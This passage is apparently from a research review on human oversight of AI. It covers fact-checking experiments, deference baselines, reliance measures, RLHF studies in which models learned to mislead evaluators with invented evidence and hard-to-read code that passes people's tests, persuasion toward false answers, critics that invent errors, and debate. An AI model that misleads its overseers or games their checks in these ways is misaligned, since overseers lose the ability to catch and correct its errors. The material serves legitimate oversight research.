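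An audit also depends on experts being able to recognize the errors. A missed tumor becomes easier to detect as it grows, even for a doctor no more skilled than the one who missed it, but an error in a long mathematical argument or a subtle bias in a research plan may be just as hard to see a year later. If the experts miss the same errors as the overseer, the estimated catch rate will be too high.

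## Fact-checking with an AI assistant: are the final judgments more accurate?

The MASAI researchers had to wait two years to learn which cancers radiologists had missed. When a question already has a known answer, researchers can check an overseer's verdict immediately. They can then report judgment accuracy, the share of final verdicts that are correct. A long critique or a confident tone improves this score only if it leads people to more correct verdicts. OpenAI's side experiment on competition programming used this measure and found no significant benefit from critiques, but the results of an Anthropic experiment with a chatbot were much more encouraging.

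### Sandwiching

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) used a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before. Researchers choose a task at which an AI model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts then check those answers. The non-experts stand in for people who will oversee an AI that knows more than they do.

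Bowman and colleagues used answer keys instead of experts. Participants answered multiple-choice exam questions on specialized subjects, or questions about a 5,000-word story they had only five minutes to look through. They could ask the model anything.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
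| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored about 10 points higher than the model's best result, and every participant scored above 71%. But each task had only four participants. Bowman and colleagues had started with five per task and dropped one from each who scored too high alone (84% and 89%) to count as less capable than the model. Excluding them fits the design, but it also removes the people the model was least likely to help.

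Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which real overseers wouldn't. They don't seem to have learned much from it, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves. Using the model raised their confidence more than their accuracy. On exam questions, average confidence was 54% without the model and 80% with it, so people went from slightly underconfident to overconfident.

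### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

*Confirmation bias* reanalyzed the data and found that participants were more accurate on exam questions when they talked to the model less. They sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a second set of data from the same team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. This casts doubt on the idea that people did well by cross-examining the model. They may instead have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. The pattern doesn't show that questioning the model hurt accuracy, because harder questions probably led to both longer conversations and more mistakes.

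A rough calculation shows how far this strategy could go. Suppose people either know an answer or guess among the four options, and can tell which they are doing:

- share of questions they know: (57.2 − 25) ÷ 75 = 43%
- accuracy if they accept the model's direct answer to the rest: 43% + 57% × 57.2% = 75.6%

Participants scored 75.4%, so the strategy could explain the entire result without any skill at judging the model's answers. The calculation slightly overestimates the strategy's score because it assumes that the model does as well on questions people don't know as on those they do. For the story questions, it gives 72%, below the participants' 76.8%. Participants often asked the model for quotations on these questions and checked them against the text, which may explain the difference. The reanalysis also found no link between accuracy and the length of conversations about stories.

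Deferring in this way helps only while people can answer some questions that the model can't. If a later model can answer every question that people can, someone who defers in this way will be exactly as accurate as the model.

### The deference baseline

*Confirmation bias* then tested people on questions that few of them could answer. In its first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on medicine, contract law, evidence law and the invented language Lojban. The researchers picked questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four. Participants knew the model was right most of the time but not always.

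Participants were 55% accurate on their own and 71% accurate after chatting with the model, but they would have been 75% accurate if they had always accepted the model's answer. The 4-point difference was statistically significant.

Participants lost accuracy by wrongly rejecting more of the model's answers than they corrected. In the published counts, 192 of the 768 verdicts concerned questions the model had got wrong, and participants answered 72 of these correctly. To reach 71% overall, they must also have rejected about 103 of the model's 576 correct answers. On two-choice questions, people do better than always accepting the model's answer only if they correct more answers than they wrongly reject, just as an overseer who flags answers needs more hits than false alarms.

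As the AI improves, there are fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil. If the AI's accuracy is *q*, an overseer beats deference only when

correction rate > rejection rate × *q* ÷ (1 − *q*)

Participants in the study corrected 37.5% of the AI's wrong answers (the correction rate) and rejected about 18% of its right answers (the rejection rate).

| AI's accuracy | Correction rate needed if the overseer rejects 5% of right answers | Correction rate needed if the overseer rejects 18% |
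|---|---|---|
| 75% | 15% | 54% |
| 90% | 45% | impossible |
| 95% | 95% | impossible |

People recognized that the model was wrong even less often than 37.5% of the time, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model switched to supporting the correct answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants noticed contradictions in its answers or worked out the correct answer by questioning it in several ways.

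An overseer who falls below the baseline can still be useful if misses are sufficiently more harmful than false alarms. Here, the overseer breaks even if a miss is only about 1.4 times as harmful as a false alarm (103 ÷ 72). The baseline also assumes that the AI will be as accurate in use as it was in the test. An AI that answered almost everything correctly but deliberately misled people on a few important questions would have a very high deference baseline, but deferring to it could be disastrous.

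Researchers should also try hard to get the AI's best answers before calculating the baseline. In the Anthropic experiment, the model scored 57.2% on exam questions when asked directly. It scored 65.6% when the researchers showed it five sample questions with answers, had it reason about each new question 20 times, and used the reasoning that a reward model rated highest. An overseer who scored 62% would have beaten the first baseline but not the second.

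### Arguments for both answers

Half of the participants in the 192-person study also read an argument from the model for each of the two answers before they chatted with it. They scored 73% and the others 69%, which was not a significant difference. In an exploratory analysis, the participants who read the arguments did significantly better than the others on the questions the model had got wrong.

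The arguments seem to have made people warier in general. Chatting with the model raised the odds that people gave its answer about fivefold without the arguments and about threefold with them. There was no clear sign that the arguments helped people doubt the model's wrong answers in particular. They also made people's probabilities less accurate overall, because the model was right on three questions out of four.

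### Research that confirms a wrong answer

People may have needed more time and outside sources. In a second study, 106 paid freelancers each answered 48 questions of the same kinds, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. For each question, everyone first read a long answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

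The lists did not improve accuracy. People were 73% accurate with them and 74% accurate without them, and neither group beat the AI. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested research questions were likely to be useful, so a better assistant might have helped.

More worryingly, people became more confident in the AI's answer after researching it, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in a later wave of the study that paid a $15 bonus for most correct answers.

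Some increase in confidence is reasonable. Suppose a right answer rests on five true claims, and a wrong one on four true claims and a false one. Someone who is 75% confident in an answer, checks one claim at random and finds it true should become 79% confident. But if the answer is wrong, the check has a one in five chance of finding the false claim, and confidence should then fall to zero. Average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to 63%. In the study it rose, so people must have been missing the false claims or giving too much weight to the true ones.

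Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4 for people who saw only the AI's answer. If each person in that second group had independently had a 74% chance of getting each question right, the standard deviation would have been about 6 points. The smaller spread suggests they mostly gave the same answers, presumably the AI's. Two of the ten unassisted people scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen an AI answer. Ten people are too few to prove much, but seeing the AI's answer may have lowered the best researchers' scores and raised the worst researchers' scores.

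### Giving people the cases the AI is unsure about

Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* reports a way to beat the deference baseline. People and an AI judged whether each of 1,918 sentences from real answers by the Gemini chatbot was accurate. Ground truth was the majority verdict of three raters specially trained in fact-checking.

The AI fact-checker broke a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded runs with formatting errors and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict.

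The AI was 87.7% accurate, while individual raters averaged 75.1%. A majority vote of the raters was also less accurate than the AI, at 80.6% according to the main text or 84.7% according to an appendix. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI was right 60.5% of the time.

The researchers therefore used human verdicts for those 280 sentences and the AI's verdicts for the other 1,638. People got about 30 more of the 280 right than the AI had, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When the raters could also see search results and quotations that the AI had selected, their majority vote on the same sentences was 84.5% accurate, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%.

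This works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, and it does not correct the AI's confident mistakes. About 125 of the AI's roughly 236 mistakes were in sentences it was confident about. Even if people had judged all 280 uncertain sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have been only about 93.5%. The researchers also chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they reported results on, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new sentences.

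### When the assistant is right and when it is wrong

The DeepMind researchers tested nine ways of presenting the AI's work, each with a group of about 72 raters. A tenth group had no help. The next table shows how accurate individual raters in three of these groups were on the 280 uncertain sentences, split by whether the AI's own verdict was right. The 45% comes from combining the published figures for its group.

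| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Raters who saw the full display did best when the AI was right and worst when it was wrong. These two large effects mostly canceled out, so the raters' overall accuracy was only 2.5 points above that of unassisted raters, a difference that was not significant.

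The drop from 61.5% to about 45% is over-reliance. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake of giving a wrong verdict when the assistant is right. Raters who saw only search results and quotations still made this mistake in about 21% of the cases where the assistant was right. But this was the only display that significantly improved accuracy when the assistant was right and did not reduce it when the assistant was wrong.

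Average accuracy can also be higher with the more dangerous display. If raters kept the same accuracy in each column, the fuller display would give better overall accuracy than the quotations alone whenever the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. If the AI were right 87.7% of the time, as it was on the full set, overall accuracy would be 81% with the fuller display and 77% with the quotations, even though raters using the fuller display would miss more of the AI's mistakes. These figures are only illustrative, because raters would probably behave differently on easier sentences. But as AI systems improve, evaluations that report only average accuracy will increasingly favor displays that encourage deference.

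Raters who saw quotations without a verdict had to reach their own conclusion, which may be why they relied less on the AI when it was wrong. The AI may also have given good quotations alongside a wrong verdict. The researchers acknowledge that judging an assistant right or wrong by its final verdict ignores the quality of everything else it provides.

Some raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they were at least 80% accurate. The fuller display still made them significantly less accurate when the AI was wrong.

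*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern in an experiment that added written explanations to AI advice. The explanations increased appropriate reliance (following right advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 or 3.8 points, depending on how the advice was presented. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations seem to have made people follow advice a little more often, whether it was right or wrong.

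### Practice

The quotations helped DeepMind's raters at first, but made no significant difference once the raters had more experience. In a later round with the same pool, unassisted individuals were 82.7% accurate on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first round, and 74.1% accurate on the uncertain sentences, up from 67.3%. Showing raters the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence reduced accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

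Practiced raters may have become good at finding the same evidence themselves, but a wrong verdict could still mislead them. The people in each round were not exactly the same, so some of the improvement may also have come from weaker raters dropping out.

Part of the gain from 89.3% to 91.3% could also be due to practice, because the researchers opened the 91.3% experiment to everyone who had taken part before, then compared it with the first round, when raters were new to the task. In the later round, people with and without help worked during the same period, and the combination of people and AI reached 90.5% with quotations and 90.3% without. This 0.2-point gap is better evidence of what the quotations added for experienced raters, although that round had fewer votes per sentence, so its results aren't directly comparable with 91.3%.

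A company that tests an assistant on new overseers and then employs them for a year could easily keep paying for the assistant after it has stopped helping them. It should keep a random group of overseers working without the assistant and compare the two groups regularly. The assistant could also become more helpful over time if it improves faster than the overseers do.

### Measuring reliance directly

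Splitting accuracy by whether the AI was right still doesn't show what the AI contributed. A person who gives the right verdict after right advice may have needed the advice or may have known the answer already. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore recommend asking for a verdict before showing the advice and again afterward. They look only at cases where the person and the AI disagree at first. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives their two measures as formulas, which amount to:

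- relative AI reliance = times the person switches to the AI's right answer ÷ times the person starts out wrong and the AI is right
- relative self-reliance = times the person keeps their own right answer ÷ times the person starts out right and the AI is wrong

Suppose an overseer answers 200 yes-or-no questions in this way.

| First verdict | AI's verdict | Questions | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
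| Right | Right | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong | Right | 50 | 40 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30 | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is 40 ÷ 50, or 80%, and relative self-reliance is 8 ÷ 20, or 40%. When the AI is wrong, the overseer's final accuracy is 8 out of 50, or 16%. But the AI caused only 12 of the 42 mistakes, because the overseer's initial judgment was already wrong in the other 30.

Neither measure is useful alone, because someone who always accepts the AI's answer has 100% relative AI reliance and 0% relative self-reliance, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse. If someone settled every disagreement at random, their two scores would add up to about 100%, however often they sided with the AI. The scores of the overseer in the example add up to 120%, so they have some ability to tell good advice from bad.

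The overseer would still do better to always defer to the AI. Their final accuracy is 74%, compared with 60% when they work alone and 75% for the AI. In the 70 disagreements, the AI is right 50 times and the overseer 20 times, so even an overseer who chooses fairly well between the two answers loses more right answers than they gain, compared with always deferring. Choosing correctly every time would raise the overseer's accuracy to 85%.

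Relative self-reliance becomes harder to measure as AI improves, because it depends on cases where the person is right and the AI is wrong. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time and people start out right on 40% of those questions, researchers would need 1,000 questions to get 20 such cases. Asking for a first verdict may also make these measures too favorable if people in ordinary use see the AI's advice first. *Human-AI Complementarity* cites earlier research in which making people decide before they saw AI advice reduced over-reliance.

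Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies with objective measures of this kind and found no agreement on which measures to use. Methods for improving reliance had positive effects in 7 studies, negative effects in 5 and no clear effect in 6. Twenty of the studies used novices, so the problem of practice may affect much of this field.

Asking people how much they trust an assistant is easier but less informative. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on an AI system predicted only 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. A person can trust an assistant and follow its advice without being able to tell when it is wrong. In the same study, people who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the system less, and those who used its explanations tended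 to report relying on it more. That fits the DeepMind results, but people chose what to use, so the evidence and explanations may not have caused the difference.

### Results across hundreds of experiments

People with AI help usually do better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, expressing differences in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring systems. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell 0.23 standard deviations short of the people or the AI alone, whichever did better.

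The average conceals a sharp split. When people were better than the AI, working together beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

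In more than 95% of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person made the final decision. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, this is a problem for overseeing AI systems that are better than people at the task, because giving a person the final say would tend to lower accuracy.

The pattern has persisted with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyze 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new to the analysis. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but scored 0.35 below whichever did better, people alone or AI alone. The agents may have extracted some data incorrectly, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

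Some of the shortfall in both analyses may be a statistical artifact. If people and AI are about equally good, whichever scores higher in an experiment will often have been lucky, which makes the comparison too demanding. With equal ability and 50 independent measurements of each, luck would account for a gap of about 0.08. The effect is smaller when one is clearly better, so it probably doesn't explain most of the shortfall.

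Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the newer analysis included a score for the AI alone. For the other 91%, we can't tell whether people would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer. So although people with AI assistance outperformed unassisted people by an average of 0.53, their input may have made the final answers worse than the AI's own in many of the systems.

Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it agrees with DeepMind's experiment, in which people improved on the AI by judging the sentences it was unsure about. Although the practiced raters were less accurate on their own (82.7%) than the AI (87.7%), dividing the work this way produced better results than either achieved alone.

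## Training for human approval: when wrong answers become more convincing

In the fact-checking experiments, the AI stayed the same while researchers varied the help that people received. During RLHF, the AI itself changes because developers train it to give answers that people rate highly. If raters can't tell some wrong answers from right ones, training may make the wrong answers more convincing. Raters would then judge less accurately even if they worked just as carefully.

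Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two language models of about 7 billion parameters each, which was small even then. One model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs, which counted as correct only if they passed every official test (34 per problem on average).

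Both tasks had answer keys, but the training rewarded stand-ins for human approval instead:

- **Task-specific reward (question answering):** a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments.
- **General reward (question answering):** a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena.
- **Programming reward:** a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. People in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two people.

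Wen and colleagues then had 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

### Approval and correctness

The experiment used four measures:

- **Correctness:** the share of answers that are right according to the answer key.
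- **Approval:** the share of answers that evaluators think are probably right.
- **Evaluation error:** the share of evaluators' verdicts that are wrong.
- **False positives:** the share of wrong answers that evaluators approve, counted only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the terms used earlier, these are misses.

The last measure includes only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Otherwise, the approval rate for wrong answers could rise simply because training changed which questions the model got wrong. Suppose a model gets 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones wrong, and people approve 20% of its wrong answers to the easy questions and 60% of those to the hard ones, or 40% overall. If training corrects all the easy answers, the rate rises to 60% even though no wrong answer has become more convincing. Each reading question also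 had only two options, so a model that got one wrong both times must have chosen the same answer, and only its argument can have changed.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | barely changed | barely changed | barely changed |
| Approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluation error | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
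| False positives | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

A developer who looked only at approval would have concluded that all three models had improved. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss.

More false positives could just mean that evaluators had become more lenient, but then they should also have approved more of the correct answers. Approving a wrong answer raises both approval and evaluation error, while approving a right one raises approval and lowers error. If correctness stays the same, then:

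change in approval of correct answers = (change in approval − change in error) ÷ (2 × share of answers that are correct)

For programming, approval rose by 14.3 points and error by 14.4, so approval of correct programs hardly changed and nearly all the extra approval went to wrong ones. About half of the answers to the reading questions were correct, so approval of correct answers rose by about 2 points with the general reward and fell by about 10 with the task-specific one. In all three cases, people became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

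Evaluators tried at least as hard on programs from the trained model, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds, compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of individual evaluators, depending on the setup. Wen and colleagues compared each evaluator's error rates before and after the model's training, which avoids treating every verdict as independent. But only ten people judged programs, and that result was barely significant (p = 0.049).

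To see whether the imperfect rewards were responsible, the researchers also trained versions of the model using the answer key itself as the reward. Correctness rose, and false positives increased much less. This is good evidence that the choice of reward mattered, although the result for reading questions is harder to interpret. The model's arguments on those questions were unconvincing, and evaluators often marked themselves unsure, which counted as not approving. Some wrong answers may therefore have failed to win approval because the model explained them badly, not because people spotted the error.

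### How the answers misled people

The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training, but the evidence became more convincing after training, when earlier it had often been irrelevant or made no sense. In one example, the trained model argued that open-access publishing increases publishers' funds and supported this with invented statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The trained model also selected genuine passages that seemed to support the wrong answer. Its arguments were more consistent, whereas the original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other.

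Wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all three to five tests. The trained model had never seen those tests, so it had apparently learned something general about the kinds of test people write. It also made fewer of the errors that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

The trained model's code was also harder to read. It used fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators relied more on their tests. In one case, its program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program, but only the original model's error was easy to find.

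### Disputes about the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that flaws in the training setup may have produced much of the effect. They agree that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that this experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF.

Chandna and colleagues found that the training code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given none of the passage, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the original code, the model learned to give the same option, A or B, about 98% of the time.

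They then gave the full passage to both the model and the general reward model, switched to a newer model that could handle longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the newer model but removed the passage, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

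In a response included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues said that many companies cut long texts in training. They also said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model, because people with limited time can't check every answer against a long document. Withholding it is a reasonable way to study what happens when raters can't check a claim at all. But their paper had described its setup as standard practice and didn't mention that the passages were cut, so its question-answering figures are poor estimates for RLHF in general.

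The corrected run doesn't show that wrong answers stayed equally easy to recognize, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation. A model can become more accurate while its remaining errors become more convincing. Suppose false positives had still risen from 46.7% to 70.2%:

- original training: wrong answers that people approve go from 22% of all answers (48% × 46.7%) to 35% (50% × 70.2%)
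- corrected training: they go from 24% (51% × 46.7%) to 20% (28% × 70.2%)

In the corrected version, users would be better off because fewer wrong answers would get through, but the overseers would be much worse at catching the ones that remained. Measuring only accuracy or only false positives would miss one of these effects.

The programming result is less open to doubt. The training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that was hard to read. But the critics wrote in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. Nobody seems to have rerun the programming experiment with people.

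The time limits are another weakness, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge. At 250 words a minute, a passage of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read, and evaluators had three minutes. With an hour, they might have noticed most of the invented evidence. They might also have found the hidden bugs in the programs, though students already used about nine of their ten minutes. Results from models this small also can't show how the balance between accuracy and persuasiveness changes as models get better at both.

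### Persuasion toward false answers

Experiments with stronger models have tested more directly whether people can be persuaded of wrong answers, by instructing the AI to argue for them. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to ten two-choice questions. Some people worked alone, while others chatted with an AI or with a person whose pay depended on persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

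| Persuader | Accuracy alone | Persuader argues for the truth | Persuader argues for a falsehood | Share of truthful arguments needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid people | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 55% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 68% |

The last column comes from a simple formula. If a truthful argument raises accuracy by T points, a false one lowers it by A points, and a share *s* of the arguments are truthful, then

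average change in accuracy = *s* × T − (1 − *s*) × A

This is positive when *s* is greater than A ÷ (T + A). For Claude, that threshold is 15.1 ÷ (12.2 + 15.1), or about 55%.

People gave the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer human persuaders argued for 59.9% of the time. But with equal numbers of true and false arguments, average accuracy was 68.8% with Claude and 70.2% with human persuaders, the same as for people working alone. If 80% of the arguments had been truthful and people had responded in the same way, accuracy would have been 77% with Claude and 75% with human persuaders. Whether an assistant's persuasiveness helps or harms accuracy therefore depends on how often the assistant is right, which we can't tell from how often people change their minds.

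People may learn to ignore an unreliable AI, but they seem to need to find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five reasoning questions with an AI. On the first four, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Some people learned the correct answer after each of these conversations (feedback), and others did not. On the fifth, the AI always disagreed with the person's own answer. The table shows how often people then switched to the AI's answer.

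| AI's record on the first four questions | Unsure, feedback | Unsure, no feedback | Sure and correct, feedback | Sure and correct, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% | not tested | not tested |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

The first two columns come from separate experiments, each ending with a question that people were unsure about. The other two come from a single experiment with random assignment, ending with a question that people had answered correctly with about 95% confidence. Without feedback, the AI's record made no significant difference in either case. Overseers of AI usually work without feedback, since someone who could quickly look up the right verdict would have little need for a critic.

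The AI was more persuasive when it was right, but mainly with people who were already confident. Across the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that true answers were about 17 percentage points more likely than false ones to persuade someone who was 90% confident. For someone who was 50% confident, the difference was only about 1 point. Unfortunately, overseers are most likely to want a critic's help when they are unsure.

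The AI's argument influences people as well as its recommendation. In the experiment with confident people, a message stating only the AI's answer changed 17% of final verdicts, while a conversation changed 42%. After adjustment for other tactics, the odds of persuasion were about 1.8 times as high when the AI flattered the person and about 1.6 times as high when it made misleading statements. These are only correlations, and the people who labeled the conversations often disagreed about which statements were misleading.

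In all of these experiments, researchers told the AI to argue for false answers, so the results are good evidence that capable models can talk people into mistakes, but not that ordinary training produces models that try to. Most participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues were psychology students with no special knowledge of the questions, so experts might be harder to mislead.

### Critics that learn to change minds

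A critique is also an argument, so a developer who trains a critic to change overseers' verdicts could run into the same problem. The overseer in the earlier example reviewed 1,000 answers, missed 10 of the 50 bad ones, and correctly approved 855 good ones. A critic that reports only real errors could turn at most 10 approvals into rejections, while one that also invents convincing errors could overturn up to 855 more. If the reward counts every changed verdict equally, training may favor the critic that invents errors, even though it makes the overseer less accurate.

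An AI critic can invent an error without intending to deceive. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes critics that objected to correct programs after tracing the code incorrectly. An overseer who doesn't repeat the trace can mistake such an objection for careful review.

Rewarding only helpful changes doesn't fully solve the problem. *Critique-RL* (2025) tested different rewards for an AI critic whose comments another AI used to revise its answers to math problems. When the reward focused on correcting wrong answers, the critic corrected more of them, but it became aggressive and did little to stop the other AI from changing right answers to wrong ones. Two other rewards protected right answers but made the critic too cautious to correct many wrong ones. A developer who reported only how many wrong answers were corrected would prefer the aggressive critic.

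A developer could reward the critic when the overseer reaches the correct verdict. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tried this with an AI judge in place of a person. The critic's reward improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were noisy or hard to change. This reward at least counts a persuasive falsehood as a failure, but it requires questions with known answers, and the critic may behave differently on other questions.

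### A test with sound and unsound critiques

To find out whether critiques inform overseers or merely persuade them, researchers can show them critiques that deserve to be ignored. The test needs both correct and incorrect outputs, with two kinds of critique for each:

| | Sound critique | Unsound critique |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect output | Identifies the real error | Defends the output, or objects to a part that is fine |
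| Correct output | Explains why the output holds up, or notes a real but minor flaw | Invents a serious error |

The overseer gives a verdict, reads one randomly chosen critique, and gives a second verdict. A control group takes a second look without a critique, because people sometimes change their minds anyway. Researchers count changes toward the truth and away from it. If the help is good, overseers often change toward the truth after sound critiques and rarely change away from it after unsound ones. If they follow sound and unsound critiques equally often, they are deferring to the critic.

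Overseers should also say what they think is wrong with the output. *RealCritic* (2025) notes that a critique can correctly label a solution wrong but misidentify the faulty step. An overseer who trusts such a critique will reach the right verdict but may change a correct step and leave the real error in place.

The two kinds of critique should have similar length and tone, and the same source label. *Label Over Logic?* (2026), which had people rate the logic of sound and fallacious comments, shows why the label matters. In the control group, sound comments scored 1.47 points higher than fallacious ones. The gap was 1.28 points when comments were labelled as written by an AI and only 0.42 when they were labelled as written by a person. A critic could therefore appear safer or more dangerous depending on who the overseer believes wrote the critique.

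We can use the same counts to compare two real critics. Suppose overseers judge 100 correct and 100 incorrect outputs, and at first judge 70 of each correctly. Each critic then leads them to change 40 verdicts.

| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect outputs: changes toward the truth | 26 | 16 |
| Incorrect outputs: changes away from it | 2 | 4 |
| Correct outputs: changes toward the truth | 8 | 4 |
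| Correct outputs: changes away from it | 4 | 16 |
| **Total verdicts changed** | **40** | **40** |
| Incorrect outputs rejected in the end | 94 | 82 |
| Correct outputs approved in the end | 74 | 58 |
| **Accuracy (70% before)** | **84%** | **70%** |

The critics are equally persuasive, but only A makes judgments more accurate. A study that used only incorrect outputs, as the main CriticGPT tests did, would show only that B raised the catch rate from 70% to 82%.

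Only changed verdicts help distinguish such critics, so the test can require a lot of data. If 60% of a critic's changes are toward the truth, researchers need about 200 changed verdicts for an 80% chance of showing that the share is above half. If the critic changes one verdict in five, they need about 1,000 verdicts in total, and more if the same few people give many of them.

*EduPanel* (2026) reports a similar test of its system, in which AI judges rate teaching videos. Experts reviewed correct AI ratings and planted errors, with a misdirection rate of 17% and a constructive-adoption rate of 16%. These rates aren't directly comparable because they have different denominators. The 17% is a share of the ratings that experts revised after seeing a planted error, while the 16% is a share of all ratings where the AI was right. Experts revised 21% of the 312 ratings with planted errors, so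 misdirection affected only about 3.6% of them (17% × 21%). Researchers should report changes in both directions as shares of all verdicts, or at least publish the counts.

Overseers may find it easier to reject unsound critiques written by researchers than those from a critic trained to persuade. A developer could therefore train a second critic to persuade overseers to accept false verdicts, and use its most successful critiques in the test. The developer would need to update the results whenever the critic in use becomes more persuasive.

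## Debate: does the process favour the true answer?

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is meant to protect an overseer from misleading arguments by giving another AI a reason to expose them. Two AIs argue for opposing answers in front of the overseer, called the judge, who may be much less capable than they are. Developers train both AIs to win. The proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. If so, an AI trained to win should learn to argue for the truth.

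Most experiments measure how often the judge picks the right answer. But the proposal also depends on whether an AI does better by being honest, and a judge can be highly accurate even if the process doesn't reward honesty.

### One adviser or two opponents

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer and the judge can question it. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge, although a chatbot is normally right more than half the time.

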